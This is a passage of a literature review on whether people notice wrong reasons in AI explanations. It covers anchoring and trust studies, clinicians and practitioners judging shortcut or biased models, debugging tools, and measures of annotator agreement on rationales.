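Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found that anchoring effects can be substantial. They gave 110 students a tool for searching cooking videos and asked them to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool ran on a real model that was good at recognising some ingredients and bad at others. Some students began with rules that the model handled well, and the rest began with rules that it handled poorly.

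Students who saw the model's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Nourani and colleagues think that the students who saw the strengths first relied too much on the tool. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the model recognised the ingredients it was good at.

Half of the students also saw explanations, which showed the relevant video segments and what the model had detected in them. The explanations made no significant difference to the students' mistakes. Both groups correctly predicted whether the tool would match a new video frame to a search about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but the students who saw explanations were more confident.

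Pesenti and colleagues doubted that the result applies to explanatory interactive learning, because the students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the model. Their first experiment kept the overall share of correct boxes at 60% but varied when the errors came. The share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. Average accuracy was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. Answers to a questionnaire about trust and perceived accuracy were also nearly identical, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 7.

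The second experiment varied the model's quality before the update. Participants clearly noticed the differences. Their agreement with the model was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 when 40%, 60% and 80% of the boxes were right (perfect correction would have given 0.51, 0.68 and 0.84). After a five-second pause, while the model supposedly learned from everyone's feedback, all three groups saw the same 40 photographs, and agreement was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that the model has changed. A small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of a difference, since they had calculated that 330 participants would give an 82% chance of detecting even a small-to-medium effect.

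One order effect is easy to interpret. When the box was wrong and the photograph difficult, people who had met many errors early agreed with the model less (0.19) than the other two groups (both 0.24). The difference is small, but it appeared where people were least able to judge the box by eye. On an easy photograph, people can see that a box is in the wrong place whatever they think of the model. In the cooking task, by contrast, students had to decide how far to trust the tool's search results, so their first impression of the tool could influence them more. Order effects may therefore be larger for explanations that people cannot easily check, but neither of the two face experiments tested this.

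### Faults that looking cannot settle

Almost anyone can recognise a misplaced box around a face. Participants knew what a face looks like, knew that every photograph contained one, and had instructions that defined the right answer. Lay users have none of these advantages when a shortcut looks plausible. They can easily see a hospital tag on an X-ray, but they cannot tell just by looking whether the model should use it. No classifier produced the boxes, so the experiments also could not test whether the corrections would have improved one.

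The six-second limit, by contrast, may make lay users seem less able than they are. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that time pressure strengthened anchoring, the tendency of a person's own judgement to shift toward a displayed prediction or explanation. Still, more time would mainly help with faults that a closer look can reveal.

When the task is detecting fake hotel reviews, examining an explanation closely tells lay users very little about whether its reasons are wrong. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), lay participants studied classifiers that separate genuine reviews from fake ones. People classify about 60% of such reviews correctly, while the classifiers got 88% to 90% right, using cues that few readers would think of. One explanation highlighted "My" and "family" as signs of a fake, perhaps because invented reviews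 talk about the traveller instead of the hotel. An annotator could only guess whether "family" was a wrong reason.

The participants practised on 20 reviews and then took tests on 10 others, shown without highlights. With the simpler of the two classifiers, people who had seen highlights during practice predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for those who had not. Participants also tried to edit each review until the output changed. During practice, people with highlights succeeded on 37% of the reviews and people without them on 8%, but in the tests the figures were 16% and 15%. People could follow the highlights without learning much about how the classifier worked, although the test edits of those who had practised with highlights lowered its confidence somewhat more.

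A more recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used artificial time-series curves so that its 200 participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A simulated AI had sorted the curves into two classes, and a heat map on each curve was meant to mark the stretch behind the decision. Depending on the group, the heat maps overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new curves.

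Participants predicted less accurately with 70% overlap than with fully correct maps, but lowering the overlap further to 55% did not make their predictions any worse. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants did well. Some of those who predicted accurately then described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. This is a serious obstacle to correction, because a person has to name a feature to object to it. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their actual performance only when the maps were fully correct, so people with faulty maps couldn't tell from their own sense of understanding that the maps were wrong. An uninformative map may even be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people shown such maps predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately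 than people shown no explanation.

None of these participants had to judge whether a reason was acceptable. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested something closer to this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model whose reasons almost everyone would reject. It predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly below the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass. Each of 83 lay participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions, and some also saw accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and similar candidates from the training data. All this information was accurate, but none of it indicated that the model based its predictions only on race and gender.

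Nobody worked out the whole rule, but three people got part of it, for example by naming race together with family income. Of the 28 who saw the least information, 12 raised some problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the two groups that saw more. People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. This fits *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, which describes how people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains.

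The experiment is a harsh test because participants had to infer the rule from eight predictions. An explanation that listed race as the most important feature would have made the fault much easier to report. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied 818 non-experts who looked at visualisations of biased models. Showing explicit values for each feature's influence improved their detection of bias, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Simpler charts also made people perceive more bias, even when they understood the model no better. That looks more like a greater willingness to report bias than a better ability to detect it. If such feedback were used to correct a model, it could raise the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

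### Seeing a bad explanation without acting on it

People may also notice a bad explanation and do nothing about it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the age of a person in a photograph. Most of them saw a model's estimate first, in some groups with a saliency map. The estimates always came from the same fairly good model, but the maps were of three kinds:

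- A strong map came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes, mouth and lines of the face.
- A spurious map came from a second model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter the older the person was. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- A random map highlighted an arbitrary patch near the edge of the picture.

The study measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the model's estimate, and neither the spurious nor the random maps lowered it significantly. The maps also made little difference to accuracy. Participants' guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years with the model's estimate alone. The average error was 8.0 years with the strong maps, 8.5 with the spurious ones and 8.7 with the random ones. Participants later rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the strong maps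 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71.

Some of these people did see the fault. One described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was sensible, since the estimates came from a good model and the faulty maps had nothing to do with them. The null result is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with random maps moving people's guesses almost a year and a half further from the estimate, a sizeable change.

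The fault in a random map is much like the one in the blurred-face experiments, where the marked region also missed the face. Most people in those experiments moved the box, because that was their task. Participants in the age experiment were asked to guess an age, and could use the map to help them. Asking people directly whether an explanation is right probably matters a good deal, so results about trust are weak evidence of how many faults people would flag if asked. They do show that users cannot be counted on to become suspicious on their own, and that their continued reliance on a model should not be taken as approval of its reasons.

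An explanation can also make an error look more acceptable. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people how strongly they agreed that a network had classified handwritten digits correctly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some participants also saw the three training images that best explained the classification, while the others saw three unrelated digits. For example, a 6 that the network had misclassified as a 0 appeared beside training images of 0s that looked rather like 6s.

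The explanations raised the average rating of wrong classifications from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. They made no reliable difference to the ratings of right ones or to trust in the system. The effect is small, since participants still firmly rejected the errors, but the explanations made them more lenient towards errors even in reading digits, a task at which ordinary adults are experts. Perhaps some participants were rating how understandable the mistake was. Seeing more errors also raised the ratings of wrong classifications, and by more. Participants rated mistakes 1.23 on average when the system's error rate was 3%, 1.93 when it was 30% and 1.99 when it was 60%.

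Studies of newer explanations written in fluent text had similar results, though they too concern wrong answers rather than wrong reasons. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when these came with an explanation written by a language model. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and the accuracy of people's decisions hardly changed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants followed a wrong suggestion in about a third of cases. Text explanations seemed most convincing to those with no previous experience of AI, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

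## How well domain experts and machine-learning practitioners spot wrong reasons

Spotting a wrong reason can take knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how models fail, or both. Suspecting a feature in the first place is closer to an engineer's work, since engineers know that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds and stray marks. But an engineer may be unable to tell whether a shadow on an X-ray is a stray mark. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. A doctor, for example, knows that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, though they may not expect a model to use it as one.

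### Clinicians shown a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them were randomly assigned to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions, six of which came with a prediction, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

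The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but 11.3 points below baseline when they saw a biased model's predictions. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not make up for this loss. Yet the explanations revealed the biased model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

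Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely cause, since clinicians know what pneumonia looks like. But they only had to diagnose patients, so the trial didn't measure how often they spotted a faulty explanation. Some may have found a highlight odd and accepted the prediction anyway, as people did in the age-guessing experiment. Still, if many had noticed the fault and discounted the prediction, the group with explanations should have lost clearly less accuracy than the group without.

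The gain of 4.4 points combines the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation, so it is not evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes one that measured the two effects separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. Only the gain from the prediction was significant.

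### A plant scientist's rule

An expert did judge the explanations in another experiment, reported in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). The researchers cut discs from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot, then trained networks to tell them apart. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Its accuracy was 99%, with both classes weighted equally.

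The team found this suspicious because the task is hard and only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, the nutrient jelly under the discs, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves, so it was a genuine sign of infection in that laboratory, but it would not help in a field, where there is no agar.

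A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that relying on the background is always wrong. The team used this one rule to make a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the network now relied on the leaf and, for infected samples, often on the spots.

No images lacked the shortcut, so the team made some by painting over the backgrounds of the test images with an average colour. When that colour came from other backgrounds, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When it came from whole images, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one 82%.

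The same rule worked less well on ordinary colour images, although the physiologist was just as right about the task. No penalty strength the team tried made the colour-image network ignore the agar completely. The hyperspectral network had relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, so a network limited to visible light could learn less from the leaf itself.

The expert did not need to know the right reason to correct the network. Schramowski and colleagues point out that in the early stages of the disease, even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation would be. She could rule out the agar as a reason, but on a leaf without symptoms she could hardly have said whether the network was using the right patch of tissue.

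The experiment shows that one correct judgement from an expert can repair a network, but not how reliably plant scientists make such judgements. The team simulated the interaction by applying the rule to every image, so nobody counted how many faulty or sound maps the physiologist would have flagged when judging them one by one. The fault was also easy to describe and affected the whole infected class.

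A blanket rule saves a lot of work, but any mistake in it applies to every image. If the network had used the background as a suppressor, for example to correct for changes in lighting, the rule would have made the network worse.

### Practitioners who noticed the background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

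One model was sound. Another was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, with beagles in front of a canyon and boxers in an empty room. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its predictions gave little sign of a problem. The remaining models had more obvious defects: random training labels, a final layer reset to random values, or test photographs of breeds absent from the training data.

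Participants firmly rejected the models with obvious defects, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and the maps played little part in their decisions. Participants were much less sure about the model that relied on image backgrounds. Most reported that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some still recommended the model.

How well people told the model with the shortcut from the sound one depended on the type of map. With plain input gradients, the average rating was 3.88 for the sound model and 2.35 for the model with the shortcut. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.98. People who saw integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, rated the model with the shortcut (3.05) slightly higher than the sound one (2.81).

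These ratings measure detection imperfectly, because someone may see that a model relies on the background and still think the product is fit to sell if it names the breeds correctly. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging (2021)* describes a cleaner test from earlier research, in which people see explanations for two similarly accurate models, only one of which is faulty, and choose the model they prefer. General reluctance to reject a model cannot affect the result, because they have to pick one.

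Adebayo and colleagues also caution that participants may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar. Most engineers could not check X-ray labels by eye, so they might pay more attention to the maps, but they would also know less about what the maps should highlight.

### Knowing the shortcut beforehand

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers in a similar way, and told a randomly chosen group of them about the shortcuts the models might have learned. Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so the results describe a mixed group. The study compared SmoothGrad maps with TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a model's score for a class responds to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. Influence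 functions find the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Explanation (median rating, 1 to 5) | Sound model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had been told about the shortcuts and given TCAV scores judged the shortcut model unfavourably. Among people who had not been told, all three kinds of explanation significantly lowered the model's median rating, from 4 to 3, but a rating in the middle of the scale would not stop anyone from using the model. Influence functions also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, which suggests they made people more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart.

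There is no sign that warning people about possible shortcuts helped on its own. Without an explanation, people who had been warned gave the sound model a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale and the faulty one a 4. Medians on such a scale are coarse, so the faulty model's higher rating may mean little. With SmoothGrad, the median ratings were the same whether or not people had been warned.

TCAV only tests the concepts that a user thinks of. If nobody suspects the hospital tag, nobody collects images of tags, and the scores for other concepts do not reveal the problem. Saliency maps have a similar limitation. In the hand X-rays from the same paper, the tag appeared only on images of children just before puberty, so a person sees it highlighted only if they open an X-ray with a tag and ask for the map that explains that age group.

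Subject knowledge can therefore help before anyone looks at an explanation. A radiographer who knows that hospitals tag their images can suggest testing whether the model relies on the tag, even without knowing how networks learn. Neither Adebayo study tested this, because the participants judged dog breeds and the researchers chose what to suspect.

### Searching through many explanations

In practice, engineers look at only a small share of a model's explanations. For *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five people who build image networks professionally. One said he usually has to settle for checking the images the model got wrong, or even fewer. This misses every case in which the prediction is right but the reason is wrong. Another compared using saliency maps to cherry-picking, because nobody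 can tell whether a few bad maps reflect a real pattern or noise.

Grouping similar maps can reduce the work, since an expert can judge a few strategies much faster than thousands of maps. Schramowski and colleagues grouped the maps for their leaf images and found that the hyperspectral network used just two strategies, relying on large areas of the leaf for healthy samples and on the agar for infected ones. The expert must still decide which strategy is wrong, and a shortcut that affects only a few images could go unnoticed in a larger group.

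Sun and colleagues built a tool called DeepFuse that automates more of the search. An object detector lists the things that a network's saliency maps cover, such as people, bicycles or ties, and the user chooses which are relevant to the task. The tool then sorts the maps into reasonable and unreasonable ones and proposes a better outline for each unreasonable one. The user can overrule the sorting and redraw the outlines before the network trains on them.

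In a study by Sun and colleagues, twelve developers used a tool to correct a network that classified photographs of people as male or female. The researchers had put a green star in the corner of a third of the training photographs of men. In the test photographs, the star appeared on every woman and no man, and the network got only 47.6% right. All twelve developers recognised the star's effect. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had screened the developers for an understanding of misplaced attention and explained the problem beforehand, and the tool pointed out suspicious attention maps.

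After the corrections, the twelve networks had an average accuracy of 82.95%. Most of the improvement came from extra training, which raised accuracy to 79.0% even without the developers' corrections. The corrections added about 4 points. All twelve corrected networks did better than the single uncorrected one, but with only one network for comparison, some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The corrections had a clearer effect on the maps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the highlighted area and the person averaged 0.39 with corrections and 0.26 without.

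The developers spent about 25 minutes on 500 photographs, or three seconds each, so they must have accepted many of the tool's suggestions with little more than a glance. The result therefore applies to developers working with the object detector, and we can't tell from it how many faults they would have found alone. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because Sun and colleagues did not count how often someone rejected a sound map.

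A more recent study has the same gap. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) asked 16 researchers and practitioners, most of them doctoral students, to look for problems in a model's written explanations of its answers to questions about pictures. Each person spent ten minutes with a spreadsheet-like table and ten minutes with ExCritique, a tool that charts automated quality scores and lets users filter the explanations by score. On average, they raised concerns about 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the table. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.04 to 1.47, so the advantage could be very small.

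Nobody checked whether these concerns were justified. Participants opened about six examples with either tool and flagged 39% of them with ExCritique and 30% with the table. The extra flags could be correct, false alarms or a mixture, and some were complaints about the automated scores rather than the explanations. A flaw in an explanation also does not necessarily mean that the model used a wrong reason, because the model wrote each explanation after choosing its answer, and a false statement in it may have had nothing to do with that choice.

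The automated scores are not fully reliable either. When asked about the relationship between a cow and a sheep, the model answered that it was symbiotic, but the correct answer was that the animals compete. The explanation got full marks on one of the three scores because it mentioned both animals, so a user who searched only for low values of that score would have missed this example. The other two scores were lower, at 0.33 and 0.48, which is a good reason to look for examples on which the scores disagree.

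### Useful according to whom

Users rated both tools highly. The developers who used DeepFuse rated it 5.92 out of 7 for helping them understand a model's weaknesses, and agreed even more strongly (6.42) that adjusting saliency maps can be effective in building future models. The ExCritique participants gave that tool a median of 6.5 for understanding the quality of explanations, compared with 5.5 for the table. Their ratings of work efficiency did not differ significantly between the two. The medical imaging review also mentions a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust.

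Such ratings cannot replace measurements of how often people spot wrong reasons. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations improved people's sense of understanding, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results. Only 15 of the 97 studies examined whether people could detect undesired behaviour in a model.

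## How often annotators disagree about the right reasons

In the sugar beet experiment, one plant physiologist decided which reasons were wrong, so the experiment could not measure disagreement between annotators. Other projects collect marks from several people for the same image or text. If two competent people often mark different parts of it, a model that learns from only one of them partly learns that person's individual choices.

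Most of the evidence concerns rationales that people marked from scratch. People who correct a model's explanation might agree more, because they all start from the same one and change only what looks wrong to them. Published agreement figures are therefore only a rough guide to how often two people would make the same correction.

### One pair of annotators, four different figures

Suppose two annotators mark the pixels a model should ignore in a 1,000-pixel image. The first marks 100 pixels and the second marks 150, including 60 that the first also marked. That leaves 40 pixels that only the first marked, 90 that only the second marked, and 810 that neither marked.

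Raw agreement is the share of pixels that both people treated the same way, which is (60 + 810) / 1,000, or 87%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the pixels that both marked by the pixels that at least one of them marked. Dice divides twice the shared pixels by the sum of the two marked areas:

$$
\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{60}{190} = 0.32, \qquad
\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{120}{250} = 0.48.
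$$

Dice is the same as the F1 score. If the first person's marks count as the truth, 40% of the second person's marks are correct (the precision), and they cover 60% of the first person's marks (the recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, again 0.48, and swapping the two people doesn't change it.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance. If one person marked 10% of the pixels at random and another marked 15% at random, they would agree on 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 78% of the pixels on average. Kappa divides the agreement beyond this level by the most that was possible:

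$$
\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} = 0.41.
$$

The figures differ mainly because the measures treat the unmarked area differently. Raw agreement counts all 810 pixels that neither person marked as agreement. An annotator who marked nothing at all would agree with the first person on 90% of the pixels, which is more than the second person managed. IoU and Dice ignore the unmarked area. Dice gives partial overlaps a higher score, but for a single pair of annotators it carries the same information as IoU, since Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). Kappa uses the unmarked area to estimate chance, so it changes if someone crops the image or adds a border, even though the marks stay the same:

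| Pixels in the image | Raw agreement | IoU | Dice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 48% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

In the smallest image, the two people marked 40% and 60% of the pixels, and random marks of those sizes would also share 60 pixels on average. A Dice score of 0.48 can therefore mean no agreement beyond chance when the marks cover much of the image, and fair agreement beyond chance when they are small.

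None of the four measures shows what the two people disagreed about. If one person draws a tight outline of 60 pixels inside the other's loose outline of 190, the IoU is also 0.32, although both may have meant the same object.

### Agreement on words and sentences

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven text datasets with human rationales and reported agreement for six of them.

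| Dataset | What people marked | Compared with | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Evidence for or against a claim | Existing rationales | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| e-SNLI | Words that show how two sentences relate | Majority of three | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MultiRC | Sentences needed to answer a question | Existing rationales | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Movie Reviews | Evidence of a good or bad opinion | Majority of two | 0.71 | 0.80 |
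| CoS-E | Words that justify a common-sense answer | Existing rationales | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | Evidence for a yes or no answer | Majority of three | 0.62 | 0.62 |

DeYoung and colleagues call this substantial agreement or better, but some of their comparisons overstate how well the annotators agreed. In three of the datasets, they compared each person with a majority vote that included that person's own vote. For the film reviews, an individual's marks covered 98.9% of the majority's on average. This is what one would expect if the "majority" of two people means the words that both marked, because each person's marks then contain all of those words. In the pixel example, two people whose marks have a Dice of 0.48 would score 0.75 and 0.57 by this method, an average of 0.66. If the two film annotators marked about the same amount of text, their direct agreement was probably nearer 0.7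 than 0.8.

Agreement also depends on the unit of marking. In FEVER and MultiRC, annotators chose whole sentences, so two people who picked the same sentence agreed on every word in it. The FEVER figure also comes from only 24 documents.

Agreement is lower for hate speech. In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers classified about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Two or three people then highlighted the words that justified the label of each hateful or offensive post, about 5.5 words on average. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the individual highlights and found an average IoU of 0.35. The average was 0.67 for HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset from 2025 in which two experts annotated comments about Brazilian politicians. The experts had a simpler choice (offensive or not), so expertise may not explain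 the whole difference.

### Agreement on image regions

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected the human attention maps used for HINT, which show where people sharpened a blurred picture. For a sample of pictures, they collected three maps per question and ranked the parts of each map by the attention they received. The average rank correlation between people was 0.62. A fixed map that favours the centre of the picture had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, so a good part of the agreement arises because questions tend to be about whatever is in the middle.

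Radiologists agree very closely on some regions. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, boxes that different radiologists drew around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of 0.92. Radiologists know what the box should contain, and the organs are large, so small differences at the edges barely affect the score.

Signs of disease are harder to outline. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had one group of radiologists outline ten kinds of finding and used a second group's outlines as a human benchmark. Both groups knew which findings were present. On average, a network's Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the first group's outlines 27% less than the second group's did. But the maps overlapped more than the second group's outlines for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and 56% more for consolidation, where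 fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Consolidation has no sharp edge, so the two groups probably drew it differently, which lowered the human benchmark.

Saporta and colleagues also asked the second group for the most representative point of each finding and checked whether it fell inside the first group's outline. On this test the network did not significantly beat the radiologists for any finding, which suggests that the radiologists disagreed more about how far a finding extended than about where it was. The two tests can give opposite results for the same X-ray. One heat map of fluid around the lungs had an IoU of 0.08 with the radiologists' outline, but its strongest point was inside that outline. Agreement on location may be enough when a person only has to tell a model that a location is wrong.

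In *DermX* (Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues, 2022), eight dermatologists each diagnosed 554 photographs, and named and outlined the features that supported their diagnosis. One photograph showed seborrhoeic dermatitis, a scaly rash. One dermatologist recognised it from a raised patch of skin. Two others wrongly diagnosed acne, one because of pustules alone and the other because of pustules, blackheads and small bumps. Jalaboi and colleagues later excluded features on which the dermatologists' agreement with one another, measured by F1, was below 0.30.

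Low overlap between experts can change how a model's explanations are judged. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports a Dice score of only 0.27 between the reasons an AI system gave and those clinicians chose for the same images, but calls this strong alignment after comparing it with the overlap among the clinicians.

### Reasons compared with labels

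Hate speech datasets give mixed results on whether annotators agree less about reasons than about labels. Lower agreement about reasons seems natural, since reasons can differ in many more ways. Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to any number of annotators. It is 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for reasons in HateBRXplain, but 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for reasons in HateXplain.

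The HateXplain result is weak evidence that annotators agree more easily on reasons than on labels. Annotators highlighted words only after a majority had classified the post as hateful or offensive, and their task was to justify that decision. Some of them had not labelled the post themselves. Disagreement about whether a post was objectionable therefore lowered agreement on labels but had much less chance to lower agreement on highlighted words.

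In DermX, the dermatologists' diagnoses had an F1 of 0.87 against the reference diagnoses, while agreement on some of the supporting features was below 0.30. These numbers measure different things, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a wide gap. A team that checks only whether its annotators agree on labels could easily miss that they disagree on reasons.

### Why annotators mark different things

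Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and the same annotator would mark something else on a second try. Sometimes an item contains several sufficient reasons, and each annotator would accept the other's marks if asked. In other cases, the annotators hold different views and would still disagree after careful discussion. Agreement scores cannot separate these cases because they are based only on the marks.

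Errors are probably common in HateXplain. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check of 597 of the 1,922 test posts, all of them posts on which a model disagreed with the human label. Two researchers considered 335 of these problematic (17% of the test set), for example because a post labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. Nobody checked the posts on which the model and the label agreed. Some of the problematic cases may reflect different views of what separates offensive posts from hateful ones, but where the label is a mistake, the highlighted words are reasons for the wrong label.

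Better instructions can reduce errors. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, three annotators marked words in each post and initially reached 61–80% agreement. After more guidance sessions, they annotated the posts again and agreed more. They may have become more careful, or they may have learned to apply the organisers' view. The dataset also treats every word of a harmless post as unmarked, so annotators automatically agree about the reasons on those posts.

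In text classification, a text often contains more than one sufficient reason for its label. A long film review may criticise the film in ten places, any three of which would justify a negative label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this by removing words at random from human rationales. On film reviews and abusive comments, a language model could still make the same prediction from the marked words after many were removed. Returning a few marked words to the rest of the text quickly made that text predictive again, so the marked words were informative but redundant. In one comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, and the model was just as confident without it because the other remained.

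When Das and colleagues showed a second group of people only the regions of each picture that others had sharpened, the group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% with the full pictures. Here too, maps that correlate only moderately with each other can evidently all contain enough to answer the question.

Agreement between annotators depends partly on their instructions. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which include enough evidence to support a decision, from comprehensive ones, which include all the evidence. Two people who each mark sufficient evidence can both be right even if they mark different words. Instructions have also varied for the common-sense questions in CoS-E. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the original annotators highlighted words that justified an answer they had been given.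 A later study asked people to choose an answer and mark each word whose removal would make them less confident. If either of two words is sufficient on its own, removing just one would not reduce confidence, so a person who followed the second instruction literally would mark neither.

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) looked for real differences of view. The study recruited 744 people in six groups, one for each combination of two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). One person from each group labelled each item and marked the reasons for their label. All six chose the same label for 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film reviews and 161 of 500 common-sense questions.

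Even on these items, the marks differed fairly consistently by group. White annotators' marks were on average the most similar to other people's, and those of young Black annotators the least similar, especially in the reviews. This consistency makes it unlikely that carelessness alone explains the differences. However, each item had only one annotator from each group, so the data can't show whether two people from the same group agree more than two people from different groups. Part of the difference could also come from marking habits, such as highlighting a whole phrase instead of one word, rather than from different opinions about the evidence.

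Muscato and colleagues studied a task closer to that of an annotator in explanatory interactive learning. Five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rated a model's highlighted words on 40 posts, and their agreement was low. One post about girls joining the Boy Scouts said the girls could bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches", arguably the word that carries the stereotype. Two people rated how much sense the highlights made as 4 out of 5, and the others gave ratings of 3, 2 and 1. In a live system, some of these people would have corrected the explanation and others would have left it alone.

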